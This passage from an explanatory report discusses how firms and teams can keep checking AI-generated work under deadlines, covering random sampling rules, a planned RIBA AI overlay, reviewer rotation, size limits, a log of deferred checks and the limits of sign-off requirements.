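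The rule for large volumes is more realistic about time. According to Pullinger and Rowlands, a firm generally doesn't need to examine every output when it automates a task or produces a large number of outputs. It must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output. The standard lets the firm choose the sample size, although this makes a large difference. If 5% of outputs have a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

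Staff facing a deadline can keep up sampling more easily than a rule to check everything, because the work doesn't grow in proportion to the output. A firm can use the samples to estimate how often the AI is wrong, which people in the hiring experiment found useful to know. Sampling does little to catch a particular fault before release, and it suits a firm that produces hundreds of similar valuations better than a team that produces one brief a week.

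No published study has yet measured whether surveyors check more under the standard. Storey and colleagues found that 14% of respondents in construction and 22% in commercial property described their organisations as strongly or fully aligned with it. These figures are a baseline, because the survey took place in the quarter when the standard came into force, and they rely on respondents' assessments of their own firms.

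Architects have less guidance so far. RIBA's Plan of Work divides a building project into stages, from the first brief to the building in use, and many practices organise their work around it. RIBA also publishes overlays, which add guidance on a specialist subject to each stage. According to CIC, RIBA announced in July 2026 that it intended to develop an AI overlay and a policy on responsible use during the year.

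An overlay could help by tying a check to a point in the work. For example, it could have someone compare an AI-written brief with the client's own words before concept design begins, when a mistake is still easy to fix. Croft and Benz describe the overlay only as a plan, so this example is a suggestion. Such guidance also depends on practices choosing to follow it in a busy week.

### Rotation, smaller submissions and a log of skipped checks

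Teams can also change the order and size of the work without waiting for a professional body. The reasons for these proposals are plausible, but no trial comparable to the bonus experiment has tested them with AI output.

Yu and colleagues recommended rotating reviewers after finding that people approved more AI-written code as they reviewed more of it. A new reviewer has had less time to form a habit, but also knows less about the product and needs longer to understand each change, so rotation could make checking worse when time is short. The clinic team can't rotate its lead, because nobody else is senior enough.

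**Limiting the size of each submission** would have stopped the hackathon student from accepting bigger pieces of code under the deadline, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read. A reviewer who sees a large change in separate parts may also miss a fault in how they fit together. AI can produce several small changes as easily as one large one, so a limit on size may need a limit on number as well.

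A team could test either measure fairly easily. It could apply a size limit in alternate months, plant a few harmless faults in the code and count how many the reviewers find in busy and quiet weeks. That count would measure quality, which the GitHub records don't.

**Keeping a log of deferred checks.** In Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, the starting point is that nobody can check everything at once. An unchecked AI idea does no harm while people treat it as provisional. The trouble begins when someone builds on it, and Celik and Al-Hashimi call the checking that is then outstanding verification debt. They propose a shared map for research teams that works roughly like this:

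1. The team records each important claim, assumption and source, and whether it came from a person or an AI.
2. It links each item to whatever depends on it.
3. It names a reviewer for each critical item and a point in the project, called a decision gate, by which the check is due.
4. At the gate, someone either completes the check or explicitly accepts the risk of going on without it.

For the clinic team, Monday's entry would read "summary not compared with transcripts", name the product manager, and set a gate before Wednesday's detailed screens. If the manager then found the omission, the links would show that the concept also depended on the summary.

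A log of this kind would address Vaughan's normalisation of deviance more directly than the other measures do, because a skipped check would stay on the list until someone did it or signed their name to accept the risk of skipping it. The weakness is that signing takes a few seconds, while reading twelve transcripts takes an hour. If the team accepted the risk every week, the log would record the skipped checks, but skipping them would still become normal.

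Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI could maintain much of the map, as long as people decide what counts as verified. Their article is a commentary with no trial, so it isn't known how much time the map would take or whether people would keep it up to date under pressure.

### A signature without the time to review

Many of these rules require a person's sign-off, as does Amazon's reported plan for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Critics object that a signature shows who is responsible but doesn't give that person time to review. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person takes part but does too little to protect anyone. Wharton argues that requiring human involvement without changing pay and accountability can give an illusion of control.

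A sign-off rule can leave less time for checking. If a new rule added ten minutes of paperwork for each of the five items the clinic team's lead has to check on Thursday, the lead would have three hours and ten minutes for checking instead of four hours, enough to cover 42% of the review instead of 53%. The patent records also suggest that a required signature doesn't by itself protect quality when review time falls.

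The objection does not apply to every signature. Someone who has to sign off on a release may refuse, and a refusal can create the missing time if it stops the work from going ahead. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. On Thursday, a lead with an effective gate could hold one pull request until Monday and cut the day's reviewing from seven and a half hours to six. That is still two hours too much, so the lead would need to hold a second item, or the managers would have to move the release.
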